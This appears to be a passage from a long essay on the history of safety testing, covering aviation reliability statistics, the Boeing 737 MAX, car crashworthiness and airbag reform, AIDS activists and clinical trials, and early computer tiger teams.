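Suppose engineers run a system for n hours and it never fails. If the chance of failure in any one hour is λ, the chance of a failure-free run is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit on λ at the rate that would give such a run only a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. Three hundred failure-free hours therefore rule out only rates above about one failure in a hundred hours.

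To rule out a failure rate above one per billion hours, engineers would need to run a system for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still take 340 years. Downer gives a lower figure of 114,000 years, which is a billion hours. A system that failed three times as often as the requirement allows would have a 5 per cent chance of running that long without a failure, and one that only just met the requirement would have a 37 per cent chance.

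This calculation also limits what a series of unsuccessful red-team attacks can show about an AI model. It assumes that the failure rate stays constant, although metal weakens with age, and that each hour is independent of the others. It also assumes that the test matches real use and that nobody changes the design along the way. And it assumes that the engineers know nothing about the system beforehand, whereas Downer's answer to the puzzle depends on what they do know.

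On paper, engineers make up for the limits of testing with redundancy, adding spare parts that take over when others fail. They then multiply the parts' chances of failure, as the FAA did for aircraft with two engines. Two independent parts that each fail once in 10,000 flights would both fail on the same flight once in 100 million, and about 30,000 trials without a failure would be enough to check each part. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) argues that regulators see all complex systems through this kind of reasoning, and that its predictions are imperfect. For example, the safety case for the Fukushima nuclear plant wrongly treated its backup generators as independent.

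### Experience in place of tests

According to Downer, the FAA can predict the reliability of a new airliner because its design differs little from earlier models. Officials look at how those models performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume that the new model will be about as reliable. An army judges its rifles in much the same way, by how often they have failed.

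This works only if designs change slowly. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were both expected to make aircraft lighter and cut fuel bills, yet manufacturers waited to adopt them until air forces had used them for decades. Downer calls this reluctance "design stability".

Even the busiest airliner model has not flown enough to prove a failure rate of one in a billion hours by itself. By Downer's count, the Boeing 737 made about 232 million flights in the 27 years to 2003. At two hours each, that is less than half a billion hours. Engineers therefore have to pool the records of different models. This still requires them to project from one airliner to a similar one, but that is a much smaller step than projecting from a test stand to an airliner.

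Experience also improves the aircraft, because investigators work hard to find out why one crashed, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years. Two de Havilland Comets, which were early jet airliners, broke up in the first four months of 1954. The wreckage of the first lay under water, and investigators could not explain the loss until after the second crash. They then found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the square windows, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Such lessons are often so specific that they lose their value when the design changes.

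Downer's main example of a design that broke with the past is Concorde, which cruised at more than twice the speed of today's airliners and needed new wings, alloys and landing gear. Only 14 entered service, and together they made about 50,000 flights. One crashed near Paris in 2000, and Downer concludes from this that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. But one crash is weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true crash rate anywhere between about one in 9,000 flights and one in two million.

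### Judging the engineers

Somebody must still decide whether a change to an aircraft is harmless, and FAA staff often know too little to judge this. An internal review in 1989 found that the staff had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because they did not understand it well enough to help set the tests or check the results.

The FAA delegates such work to experienced engineers employed by the manufacturer, who oversee tests and check calculations on aircraft they are helping to build. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) reports that the FAA had about three of these deputies for each of its own certification employees in 1980 and eleven in 1992. In 1993 Congress's auditors estimated that the deputies did 90 to 95 per cent of the regulatory work.

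Downer concludes that the FAA judges the people who build aircraft because it cannot fully judge the aircraft. An official may be unable to check a calculation about a composite wing, but can find out whether the engineer who vouches for it is competent and willing to report bad news. In 1998, the National Research Council similarly urged the FAA to examine the skills and integrity of design organisations rather than look for problems in particular designs.

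The arrangement looks like a conflict of interest, since the manufacturer pays the deputies. Official reviews have mostly argued that manufacturers want safe aircraft too, and the history of the DC-10 supports them. After a string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, TWA took out full-page advertisements saying it owned no DC-10s, and airlines cancelled their options to buy more. The aircraft's maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Such losses also give manufacturers a reason to avoid risky innovations. Downer finds the argument from self-interest credible but incomplete, because a company that has staked its future on a new aircraft also needs to get it certified on time. Certification would also be unnecessary if self-interest were enough to make aircraft safe.

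### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands lost an 18-foot length of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. The rush of air carried a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft to her death. The pilots landed the plane, and everyone else survived.

Boeing had designed the aircraft's skin to tear safely. Metal straps divided it into panels ten inches square, so that a crack would turn when it reached a strap and the skin would flap open, releasing the pressure gently. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. To test the design, Boeing drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, imitating debris from a broken engine, and the skin flapped open as predicted. Boeing also pressurised and depressurised part of a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of cycles it expected in the aircraft's lifetime, and found no major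 cracks.

That fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and flew short trips through warm, salty air. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how salt water seeped between badly glued sheets of the plane's skin and corroded them, which stressed the rivets and started tiny cracks around the rivet holes. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed that none could grow to 40 inches between inspections. They had not foreseen that many small cracks along a row of rivets could suddenly join into one.

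Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one caused by a belief that people had good reason to hold until it proved false. He later called it a "rational accident". The sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are unavoidable, but for a different reason. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a blocked filter cut off cooling water, backup valves were closed, a tag hid the light that showed they were closed, and a relief valve stuck while its indicator gave a false reading. Perrow expected such combinations of ordinary faults in systems whose parts interact in ways that operators cannot easily foresee, and where trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in.

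The two kinds of accident differ in what engineers can learn from them. The coincidences at Three Mile Island will probably never recur, and engineers learn little about valves from one that sticks. But if Flight 243 had disappeared into the Pacific, other old 737s would probably have torn open in the same way. Investigating an epistemic accident can therefore prevent the next one. Downer expects more epistemic accidents in highly innovative designs, where engineers have less experience with which to correct their beliefs.

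Aloha is a debatable example. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the airline's maintenance programme, although the airline said it had followed the FAA's rules. Engineers already knew that some early 737s had flaws that made their skins crack. Boeing could have tested an old, corroded, badly glued fuselage, but its engineers saw no reason to. Downer accepts that others may explain the accident differently, and uses it to illustrate his argument rather than to prove it.

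### Boeing's recent failures

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which sometimes made its nose pitch up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. According to *Boeing 737 MAX*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, the FAA used a more relaxed procedure for existing technology, which assumed that new 737s were largely the same as the ones it had already approved.

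The long record of earlier 737s could not show whether MCAS, which relied on a single external sensor, was safe. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing 737 MAX* (2024) recounts that this sensor failed in both crashes, and that MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the crews tried to override it. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, points out that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification", but can never perfectly define a light modification. The method therefore depends on manufacturers honestly reporting how much they have changed a design.

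Boeing was also slow to learn from the first crash. It initially focused on the airline's maintenance and suggested that the pilots were at fault, according to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024). About eight days after the crash, it warned airlines that false sensor data could push the nose down repeatedly. Yet governments grounded the fleet of nearly 400 aircraft only after the second crash, according to Communications of the ACM. Boeing then redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and stay off if only one detected a dangerous tilt. A viewpoint article from INFORMS (2019) asked what would happen if the sensor that detected no danger was the faulty one.

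On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The bolts that should have secured it were missing. Nobody died, but the seats beside the hole happened to be empty. Downer finds such a simple mistake more worrying than an obscure one, because ordinary checks should catch it. He takes it as evidence that business managers had gained influence at Boeing at the expense of engineers, but warns against drawing large conclusions from small samples. A blog post, *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure* (2019), had given a similar explanation for the earlier 737 MAX crashes, that engineers had too little power and savings were placed ahead of safety.

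### The case for analysis and organisation

Downer himself says that both the MAX crashes and the door-plug failure were avoidable, which supports those who give analysis more of the credit for aviation's safety record. Engineers can work out what MCAS would do if its sensor was wrong without a billion hours of flying.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a reply to Perrow, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that engineers can prevent whole classes of accident without predicting each one, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink. Perrow treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy, but designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or keep its parts from affecting one another. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time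 to correct mistakes. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) complains that a popular account of how engineers prevent accidents bears little resemblance to what they have done for at least 70 years.

Changes in how people work matter too. LSE's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) credits training that teaches junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. It also describes an anonymous system for reporting mistakes, which the FAA set up in 1976 and an independent unit at NASA runs. Pilots who report a mistake receive immunity, and the unit collects thousands of reports a month. Figures that Downer himself cites suggest that such measures could prevent many crashes. Of 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 with a known cause, investigators attributed 12.5 per cent to the aircraft's design or systems and 71.7 per cent to human error. Stable designs can therefore explain only part of the fall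 in crashes.

Downer could reply that reporting near misses is another way of learning from experience. He also calls rigorous analysis vital, and argues only that it can't verify failure rates anywhere near as low as one in a billion hours. A harder problem for him is deciding which designs count as stable. He mentions a study by Slayton and Spinardi in which many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as radical, but he considers the move cautious because air forces had already used them. Unless someone can say in advance which changes are radical, his theory is hard to test.

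Nuclear regulators also rely on formal calculations of reliability, but in 2011 there were only about 400 reactors, of many different designs. Downer cites estimates that serious meltdowns have happened once every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, far more often than officially predicted. With 400 reactors, that is one every three to nine years. This fits Downer's view that analysis without much experience falls short, but reactors differ from airliners in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

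### What another technology would need

For aviation's method to work elsewhere, a technology would have to run in thousands of nearly identical copies for many years. Its makers would have to change it slowly enough that lessons from old failures still applied, even when a rival offered something more advanced. Failures and near misses would have to leave evidence that investigators could recover and share. Buyers would need to know whose product had failed and be able to switch to another maker, as airlines did with the DC-10. The regulator would need to know the engineers well enough to tell whose judgement to trust.

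People would also have to tolerate the failures that makers learned from. Aviation took decades and thousands of deaths to reach its present safety record. A single reactor meltdown, unlike a plane crash, can threaten a whole region, so Downer wants governments to study the consequences of meltdowns and plan for them, even when calculations suggest that they will almost never happen.

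## How do outsiders change what is tested and what counts as proof?

Until the 1950s, most Americans who worked on road safety tried to prevent crashes and gave little thought to what happened to people's bodies during one. Police officers, driving teachers and the National Safety Council called for better roads, stricter enforcement and more careful drivers. They believed that drivers caused almost every accident and that manufacturers already made cars as safe as they could.

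The pressure to test something else came mostly from outside both this circle and the car industry. In *Safety Sells*, Albaum (2005) tells the story from the reformers' side and says he is not neutral. He worked for a car insurer and sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that campaigned for airbags and supported the book.

### From careful drivers to safer cars

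Physicians were among the first to object, because they treated the injured. Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who operated on faces that had hit dashboards, installed seat belts in his own car and designed a padded dashboard. Hugh DeHaven wanted to know how he had survived a plane crash in the First World War. After studying people who fell from great heights, he concluded in 1942 that the body can briefly withstand 200 times the force of gravity, if the force acts across the body rather than along it.

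A car's design matters in a crash because it helps determine the distance over which the driver stops. Someone who slows evenly from speed v to rest over a distance d decelerates at v²/2d. At 30 mph, a driver who stops over 60 centimetres, held by a belt while the front of the car crumples, decelerates at about 15 times the acceleration of gravity. The figure is about 180 times for a driver who flies forward and stops within 5 centimetres against a steel dashboard.

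DeHaven's research project at Cornell's medical school helped the Indiana State Police design their crash records. The project's 1952 report linked most fatal rural crashes to people being thrown out of the car. Most of those who died inside had hit a door, the steering assembly or the windshield. In 1955 the American College of Surgeons asked manufacturers for doors that stayed shut and belts that could resist 20 times the force of gravity.

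William Haddon, a public health physician in New York State, turned these findings into a theory. He and a colleague, James Goddard, distinguished the crash from the "second collision", in which an occupant hits the inside of the vehicle. They also drew on a lesson from disease control, that measures work better when they don't depend on people's continued cooperation. An energy-absorbing steering column, for example, protects careless drivers as well as careful ones. This approach became known as crashworthiness. In Pinch and Bijker's terms, a new group had found a different fault in the car, which required a different test.

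Manufacturers helped to pay for some of this research but doubted that customers cared about safety. In 1956 Ford made safety the theme of its advertising. Buyers ordered far more seat belts than the company had planned for, but Chevrolet outsold Ford early in the model year, and Ford quietly changed the theme. Many in the industry concluded that "safety does not sell". One season's sales of two brands were too little evidence to show this, and some Ford executives thought that sales would have been even lower without the campaign.

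Deaths on American roads rose from 38,000 in 1960 to 53,000 in 1966. In 1965 Senator Abraham Ribicoff held hearings at which the heads of General Motors struggled to say how much they had spent on safety research. They first said $1.2 million, in a year when the company made $1.7 billion. The company later insisted the figure was $193 million. Late that year Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that society knew more about building safer machines than about making people behave safely. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and Nader told Retro Report that they tried to trap him with attractive women. The company's president had to apologise before Ribicoff's subcommittee, and both houses of Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in 1966.

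The Act required the government to set and enforce safety standards for new vehicles, and it required manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects. The standards had to be practicable and objective. They also had to be performance standards, which specify what a car must do in a test and let the manufacturer decide how to achieve it. Both the industry and its critics liked this approach because it left engineers free to invent. It also gave great power to whoever wrote the test, since any design that passed was legal.

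Haddon became the first head of the new safety agency, later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In court, manufacturers had long escaped liability by arguing that nobody intends a car to crash. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1968, reasoning that collisions are a frequent and inevitable part of normal driving, so manufacturers should design for them. Manufacturers then shared responsibility for crash injuries, though drivers still had to drive carefully.

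In *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004), the sociologist of technology Jameson Wetmore argues that whoever controlled the precise definition of the risk had an advantage in deciding the solution and who was responsible for it. If the danger is a bad driver, the remedy is driving lessons, but if it is a rigid steering column, the manufacturer has to replace the column.

The new standards probably saved many lives, but it is hard to say how many. *Cars and Carnage* (Tedlow and Hundt, 1992) cites an estimate by the economist Robert Crandall and colleagues that road deaths would have been about 40 per cent higher without the standards. The death rate had already fallen from 8.8 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1947 to 5.2 in 1961, before any federal standard existed. It rose to 5.5 by 1965, then dropped to 2.7 by 1983. Other economists argued that people in safer cars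 drive more dangerously, a theory Crandall's group rejected.

A letter in American Scientist makes a different complaint, that Americans relied too much on cars built to protect people in a crash. Between 1979 and 2002, road deaths fell by 16 per cent in the United States and by an average of 49 per cent in Britain, Canada and Australia. People in those countries drove such cars too, so the comparison does not show that the cars failed, but it does suggest that the United States neglected other ways of saving lives.

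### Airbags and the average man

By 1976 every new car had seat belts, but an estimated 70 per cent of motorists did not use them. Reformers could try to change motorists' behaviour or the design of cars. Legal History Blog (2015), summarising a later article by Wetmore, lists proposals from the 1970s, including laws requiring people to wear belts and interlocks that linked the ignition to the belts. Nader and the insurers preferred the airbag because it worked without the driver having to do anything. Carmakers resisted for years, and airbags became common only around 1990.

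An air bag has to fill in about 25 milliseconds, before the person behind it reaches the steering wheel or dashboard. *Monitoring Air Bag Performance* (Wetmore, 2005) describes how engineers worried about people sitting too close to the bag. Laboratories ran tests with dummies that represented women of different sizes, children and babies. In 1991 a bag in an NHTSA test threw a rear-facing infant seat into the back of the car. Engineers therefore had evidence of the danger to smaller people. But the most influential test, which determined a car's government safety stars, used adult male dummies at high speed and favoured bags that inflated fast and hard, which increased that danger.

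In 1992 the carmakers asked NHTSA to require an airbag warning label. None wanted to add one alone, for fear of losing sales to competitors. IIHS opposed the request, partly because sitting close to the wheel was dangerous in any crash. NHTSA chose milder wording than the carmakers wanted. The carmakers had raised the danger to children years earlier, when they were arguing against airbags, but had then withdrawn the objection. By the 1990s the insurers and officials who had fought for airbags had their own reasons to play down bad news about airbags.

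By November 1996, NHTSA had attributed the deaths of 20 adults and 30 children to airbags. The average results for all passengers still looked good, which hid the increase in deaths among children. An IIHS analysis that year found 18 per cent fewer front-passenger deaths than expected in frontal crashes, but 33 per cent more among children under ten. NHTSA's study put the increase for children under 13 at 13.5 per cent, a figure that Albaum notes was in the report but not in the press release.

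By NHTSA's count in June 1998, airbags had killed 40 drivers and 65 passengers. Thirty of the drivers were women, and 12 of these women were no taller than 5 feet 2 inches. Of the passengers, 61 were infants or children. Most of the older children were apparently not wearing belts, and most of the infants were in rear-facing seats. Someone could use these details to blame the parents for leaving a child unbelted, or to blame the designers for building a bag that would kill an unbelted child when airbags had been meant to protect people who did not buckle up.

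The first remedy put more of the responsibility on motorists. Carmakers, insurers and officials told people to belt everyone, put children under 13 in the back and sit at least ten inches from the airbag. NHTSA also relaxed some rules to let manufacturers install less powerful airbags, which might protect slightly less well in the most violent crashes. A federal rule in 2000 then added tests with dummies the size of a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old, where earlier tests had assumed only an average man.

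Deaths attributed to airbags fell from 43 in 1997 to 11 in 2000, although many more cars had them. Wetmore reports that most experts credited the public's new habits, since few cars on the road yet had the redesigned bags. Surveys support this explanation, showing that belt use rose from 60 to 70 per cent between the start of 1996 and the end of 1998 and that more parents put children in the back. Reformers had promoted airbags because they required no effort from the public, but airbags became safer partly because people changed how they and their children rode.

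### People outside the car

Pedestrians and cyclists gained much less than car occupants from the movement for crashworthiness. Haddon and Goddard's definition of the second collision had included a pedestrian struck by a vehicle, but the reforms that followed concentrated on the people inside. *Dangerous Instrumentality* (Jain 2004) examines how American law came to treat people on the street as bystanders who could rarely hold a manufacturer responsible for the shape of a car. Crashes on American roads killed 6,700 pedestrians and cyclists in 2000 and injured another 205,000.

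Two court cases show how little the law protected people outside the car. Charles Hatch, aged six, lost an eye when he walked into the nine-inch radiator ornament of a parked Ford. State law banned ornaments that stuck out in front of the grille, but in 1958 a California court decided that the law did not apply because nobody was driving the car. David Kahn, aged seven, rode his bicycle into the tail fin of a parked Dodge. In 1963 a Texas court ruled that manufacturers did not have to make parked cars safe for children to ride into. Both courts treated driving as the only use that mattered, although cars spend most of their time parked on streets that other people use.

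Safety engineers also overlooked the people a car might hit. When an insurance company built two "survival cars" in the 1950s, with seat belts and some 60 other safety features, its engineers did not consider the outside of the car at all. Jain distinguishes crashworthiness, or how well a car protects the people in it, from "aggressivity", the danger that its bumper height and front end pose to whatever it hits. A large vehicle can do well on crashworthiness and badly on aggressivity. When Jain wrote, European regulators had recently adopted rules to make front ends less harmful to pedestrians, while American research and policy had stalled.

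Jain does not claim that suing manufacturers would have produced safer designs, and many of the deaths would have happened whatever the shape of the car. But the cases show that a reform can correct one omission from a test and leave another. Car buyers did not have to consider the safety of the people their cars might hit.

### Patients who studied their own trials

In the 1980s, people with AIDS challenged a different kind of test, the randomised clinical trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to get either a new drug or a comparison treatment, which may be a placebo with no active ingredient. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their health is probably due to the drug. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, Epstein (1995) studied how activists, most of them without scientific training, changed the way researchers ran these trials.

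For patients, a trial was also a way to get treatment. In 1988, activists from the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) wrote that giving any placebo to seriously ill people was unethical. They also objected to rules that excluded people whose laboratory results fell outside a set range or who had taken other medicines. Terry Sutton, an activist with an infection that threatened his sight, could not join a trial because he had already taken another drug for the infection. His roommate was putting off treatment to remain a "pure subject" for a better trial. *AIDS and Objectivity*, Eric Feldman's review of Epstein's later book, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds that activists asked why nobody could join two trials at once.

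Activists also disputed the endpoint, the event that researchers count to decide whether a drug works. In the 1986 trial of AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, 19 of 137 patients on placebo had died when the organisers stopped the trial, compared with one of 145 on AZT. This clear result depended on deaths in the placebo group. Activists pressed regulators to accept an earlier sign that a drug was working, such as a rise in the CD4 cells that the virus destroys. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug ddI in 1991 largely on such evidence, and a 1992 rule allowed it to approve other drugs in the same way.

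Some patients accepted risks that researchers would not. Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* (1997) describes Martin Delaney, who had joined a trial of a drug for chronic hepatitis. The drug cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet, and the researchers stopped the trial because of the drug's side effects. Delaney thought the cure was worth the nerve damage, and he later campaigned for the right of people with AIDS to judge such risks themselves.

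Epstein identifies four tactics that activists used to become credible. They began by learning the technical language. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, listed every word he did not know and turned the list into a 50-page glossary for ACT UP. The virologist Douglas Richman said that a medical student would have been punished for a talk like Harrington's first, but he came to regard Harrington as a sophisticated contributor. Epstein's work helped establish the idea of lay expertise, which is knowledge that people gain without formal credentials and that experts come to accept as relevant.

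Activists also persuaded researchers to accept them as representatives of patients, although they were a small group of mostly white, middle-class men. That status gave them bargaining power, because a trial fails if too few patients enrol or if those who enrol ignore its rules.

Activists combined moral arguments with scientific ones. Early trials had enrolled mainly middle-class white men. Activists said that excluding women, drug users and minorities was unfair, and that results from such a narrow group might not apply to everyone who would take the drug. Researchers who dismissed the complaint about fairness still had to address whether their results applied to other patients.

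Finally, AIDS activists took sides in an existing dispute among doctors. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor of medicine, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients under strict conditions to get a clean answer, from "pragmatic" ones, which include the mixture of patients and treatments that doctors see in practice. John James, a former computer programmer who edited *AIDS Treatment News*, found the distinction in an ethics textbook and told his readers about it. Activists could then cite a respected physician who had already made their case.

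Researchers broadened trial entry rules, enrolled more varied patients and let participants take other medicines. Activists became voting members of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees that oversaw AIDS drug research and sat on FDA advisory panels. Officials widened the definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women with HIV. Cancer researchers had already made many of the changes to trial design, as statisticians who moved from cancer to AIDS research knew, so the activists spread these practices more than they invented them.

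Success divided the movement. Epstein, borrowing another researcher's terms, describes a gap that opened between "lay expert" activists, who understood the science and sat on the committees, and "lay lay" activists, who did neither. An activist who later went to medical school said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Some activists also resented the access that white men had to officials. These tensions contributed to formal splits in ACT UP groups in several cities.

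The activists' views also changed. Some leading activists came to prefer strict trials because they wanted hard data, and nearly all of them eventually accepted placebos where no treatment was known to work. Their critics thought they had fallen for the glamour of science. Epstein found little or no sign that officials had co-opted them in any fundamental way, and they may have learned why researchers valued the methods they had attacked. Either way, people who join a committee to represent outsiders may soon stop thinking like outsiders.

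### What gave outsiders influence

Both groups gained access to the bodies that made decisions. AIDS activists won seats on committees, while Nader helped Ribicoff's staff plan their hearings and became the main adviser to the bill's supporters. The families of Charles Hatch and David Kahn had only the courts, which considered one injury at a time and were reluctant to judge how companies designed cars.

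These outsiders also had knowledge that insiders could use, which made them harder to ignore than if they had only complained about unfairness. DeHaven could tell engineers which parts of a car killed people. Patients could tell researchers that some trial participants were lying about their medical history or secretly taking other drugs, which the trial's records would not show.

Allies inside the system mattered as much. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had met Haddon while working for the governor of New York, later joined the Department of Labor and hired Nader as a consultant. AIDS activists worked with community doctors and government statisticians. "Outsider" is therefore a loose description, since the car reformers included surgeons, a senator and an assistant secretary, and many AIDS activists were well-educated people with professional contacts. Feldman also criticises Epstein's book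 because it describes the AIDS movement as a unified group but mainly follows gay activists from a few organisations.

The two groups differed most in what they could withhold. Patients could refuse to join a trial, and more than 1,000 people protested at the FDA in 1988 and at the NIH in 1990. Car buyers never organised a comparable boycott, and the threat to carmakers came from government instead. In 1964 Congress authorised safety requirements for the cars that federal agencies bought, and officials drew up a list of 17 devices. A New York law had already pushed manufacturers to fit seat-belt anchorages in all their 1962 models. Companies that built the same car for the whole country had a reason to accept federal rules, because they did not want 50 different sets of state rules.

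Luck and poor opposition also helped. A 1989 book summarised by NCJRS (1989), a US government reference service, calls the 1966 Act as much a failure of corporate strategy as a victory for consumers, since the four big carmakers had little presence in Washington. Without the scandal over the detectives, the carmakers might have won a weaker law.

Pedestrians lacked this kind of leverage because they don't choose the car that hits them and have nothing to withhold from its maker. Ideas for protecting them already existed, and inventors had been patenting fenders to scoop people up safely since at least 1909. Volunteers at a public AI red-teaming event may be in a similar position if the developer can release its model without them. Two successes and one relative failure are too few to prove that any of these conditions is necessary, but the pedestrians' case suggests that knowledge has little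 effect unless someone has a reason to act on it.

### Did outside pressure lower the standard of proof?

Many researchers feared that patients desperate for treatment would push them into accepting weak evidence. Epstein gives the example of a 1992 Lyme disease conference in Virginia, whose organisers reinstated several rejected presentations after patient groups demanded it. A programme committee member protested that "nonscience doesn't belong at a scientific meeting". If the organisers had good reasons for rejecting the work, its popularity with patients did not justify reinstating it.

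The objection is weaker against broader entry rules. The number of patients a trial needs to detect a difference δ between two groups is roughly proportional to σ²/δ², where σ is the spread in patients' results. If a more varied group of patients raises σ by 25 per cent, the trial needs about 56 per cent more people (1.25² ≈ 1.56). Strict rules can increase the number needed just as much if patients break them. When a fifth of the comparison group secretly takes the drug, and benefits as much as everyone else on it, the measured difference shrinks to 0.8δ. The trial then needs about 56 per cent more people (1/0.8² ≈ 1.56), and its organisers may not know it. One activist told Epstein that research is messy under either approach, and that it is better to know where the problems are.

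Trials could therefore admit a wider range of patients without weakening the proof, provided that they enrolled more people. In 1992 Rebecca Smith of ACT UP and several prominent researchers published an article calling for "really large, simple, randomized trials" in HIV. A larger trial with fewer restrictions can also show whether a drug works for the people who will take it, which a trial limited to similar patients may not.

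When regulators accepted earlier endpoints, such as a rise in CD4 cells, they took a greater risk of approving a useless drug in exchange for less risk of withholding a good one. A rise in CD4 cells matters to a patient only if it leads to better health or a longer life. In Concorde, a large European trial reported in 1993, people without symptoms who started AZT at once had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but did not live longer. But the first protease inhibitor reached American patients under the faster rule in 1995, and combinations that included such drugs soon cut deaths sharply. Whether this trade was worthwhile depended partly on how soon patients expected to die without treatment, and on whether companies finished the longer studies after approval.

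Airbags are a harder case for the reformers. They had good evidence that airbags saved adults, but millions of cars had airbags before anyone had solved the danger to children. In 1975 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, proposed a demonstration project with the manufacturers. Tedlow and Hundt report that two later historians of the agency thought the project would have built public awareness and eased the engineering problems. It might also have revealed the danger to children while few cars had airbags, but only if enough families with small children had driven the demonstration cars.

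## How did attacking one's own system become an accepted test?

Car reformers and people with AIDS had to push their way into the testing of other people's products. In computing, the owner of a system often invites people to attack it and pays them. The US military did this first, with specialists it trusted. Software companies later did it with hackers they had once blamed for their security problems.

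### War games and the devil's advocate

In the early nineteenth century, Prussian officers played Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for their own army and red ones for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). The RAND Corporation, a research institute, later ran games of this kind for the US government during the Cold War. A war game tests a plan, rather than a machine, by assigning a red team to defeat it.

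Armed forces tended to create permanent red teams after a bad surprise. Shortly before the Yom Kippur War in 1973, Israeli analysts agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. After the war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, "the opposite side", to challenge prevailing views. The Pentagon created red-team units after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question their own side's assumptions.

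The immediate reason people began attacking computers for their owners was that strangers had begun to share the machines. Popular accounts often trace red-teaming back to the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against making a candidate a saint. The office is usually dated to 1587, though the first formal mention of such an officer comes from the reign of Pope Leo X (1513–21). Some accounts wrongly place it in the eleventh century. The comparison does show that people can object more freely when objecting is their job. But the devil's advocate argued from testimony about someone who was dead, and could not test the candidate by tempting them.

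### Sharing a computer with strangers

Early computers ran one person's program at a time. In the 1960s, time-sharing systems let many people use a machine at once, with their programs and data together in its main memory. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) dates the US military's distinct concern with computer security to this change. Universities mainly needed to stop one program from accidentally overwriting another, but the armed forces also had to stop people from reading each other's files.

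The issue became clearer at a computer conference in the spring of 1967, when Willis Ware of RAND opened a special session. His RAND colleagues had already tried to break into some early systems for the government. The main speaker was Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government and was then very secretive. Peters told the audience that users' programs "must be considered to be hostile". He also guessed that a properly designed system would cost only about 10 per cent more than a barely acceptable one.

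Later that year the Defense Department set up a task force under Ware. In its classified report of February 1970, the task force set out rules for who could read what, but warned that operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test every situation that might arise. It also concluded that existing technology could not protect secrets on a machine open to people without security clearance. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), this was unwelcome because the Air Force's transport command, which ran mostly unclassified flights but occasionally had to keep a mission secret, wanted to handle both on the same computers.

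In 1972 Major Roger Schell of the Air Force commissioned another study, from a panel led by the consultant James Anderson. The panel estimated that the lack of secure shared systems was costing the Air Force $100 million a year. It also had evidence from "tiger teams", groups of specialists who try to break into a system at its owner's request. These teams had succeeded every time they tried to get past a system's controls. Majumdar and colleagues date the NSA's red teams to the 1980s, so the practice is at least a decade older than the name in this field.

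### Why patching looked futile

The panel thought repairing the holes would be difficult, expensive, and probably futile. A tiger team can list only the holes it has found. The owner can close those, but an attacker needs only one that the team missed, and the owner does not know how many of those there are.

Suppose a system has 100 holes and a new team has a 5 per cent chance of finding each. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. After the owner closes 50 holes, the chance is still 92 per cent, and with 90 closed it is 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out new holes that repairs can create. The result fits Schell's experience that serious teams kept getting in after owners had spent millions of dollars on repairs.

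Schell also saw that a system might survive an attack only because the tiger team lacked skill or imagination. A tiger team could therefore show that a system was insecure but never that it was secure. Most tests, including bird-strike tests, have this weakness to some degree, but it matters more in security because attackers, unlike birds, look for the parts that nobody tested.

### Proof in place of attack

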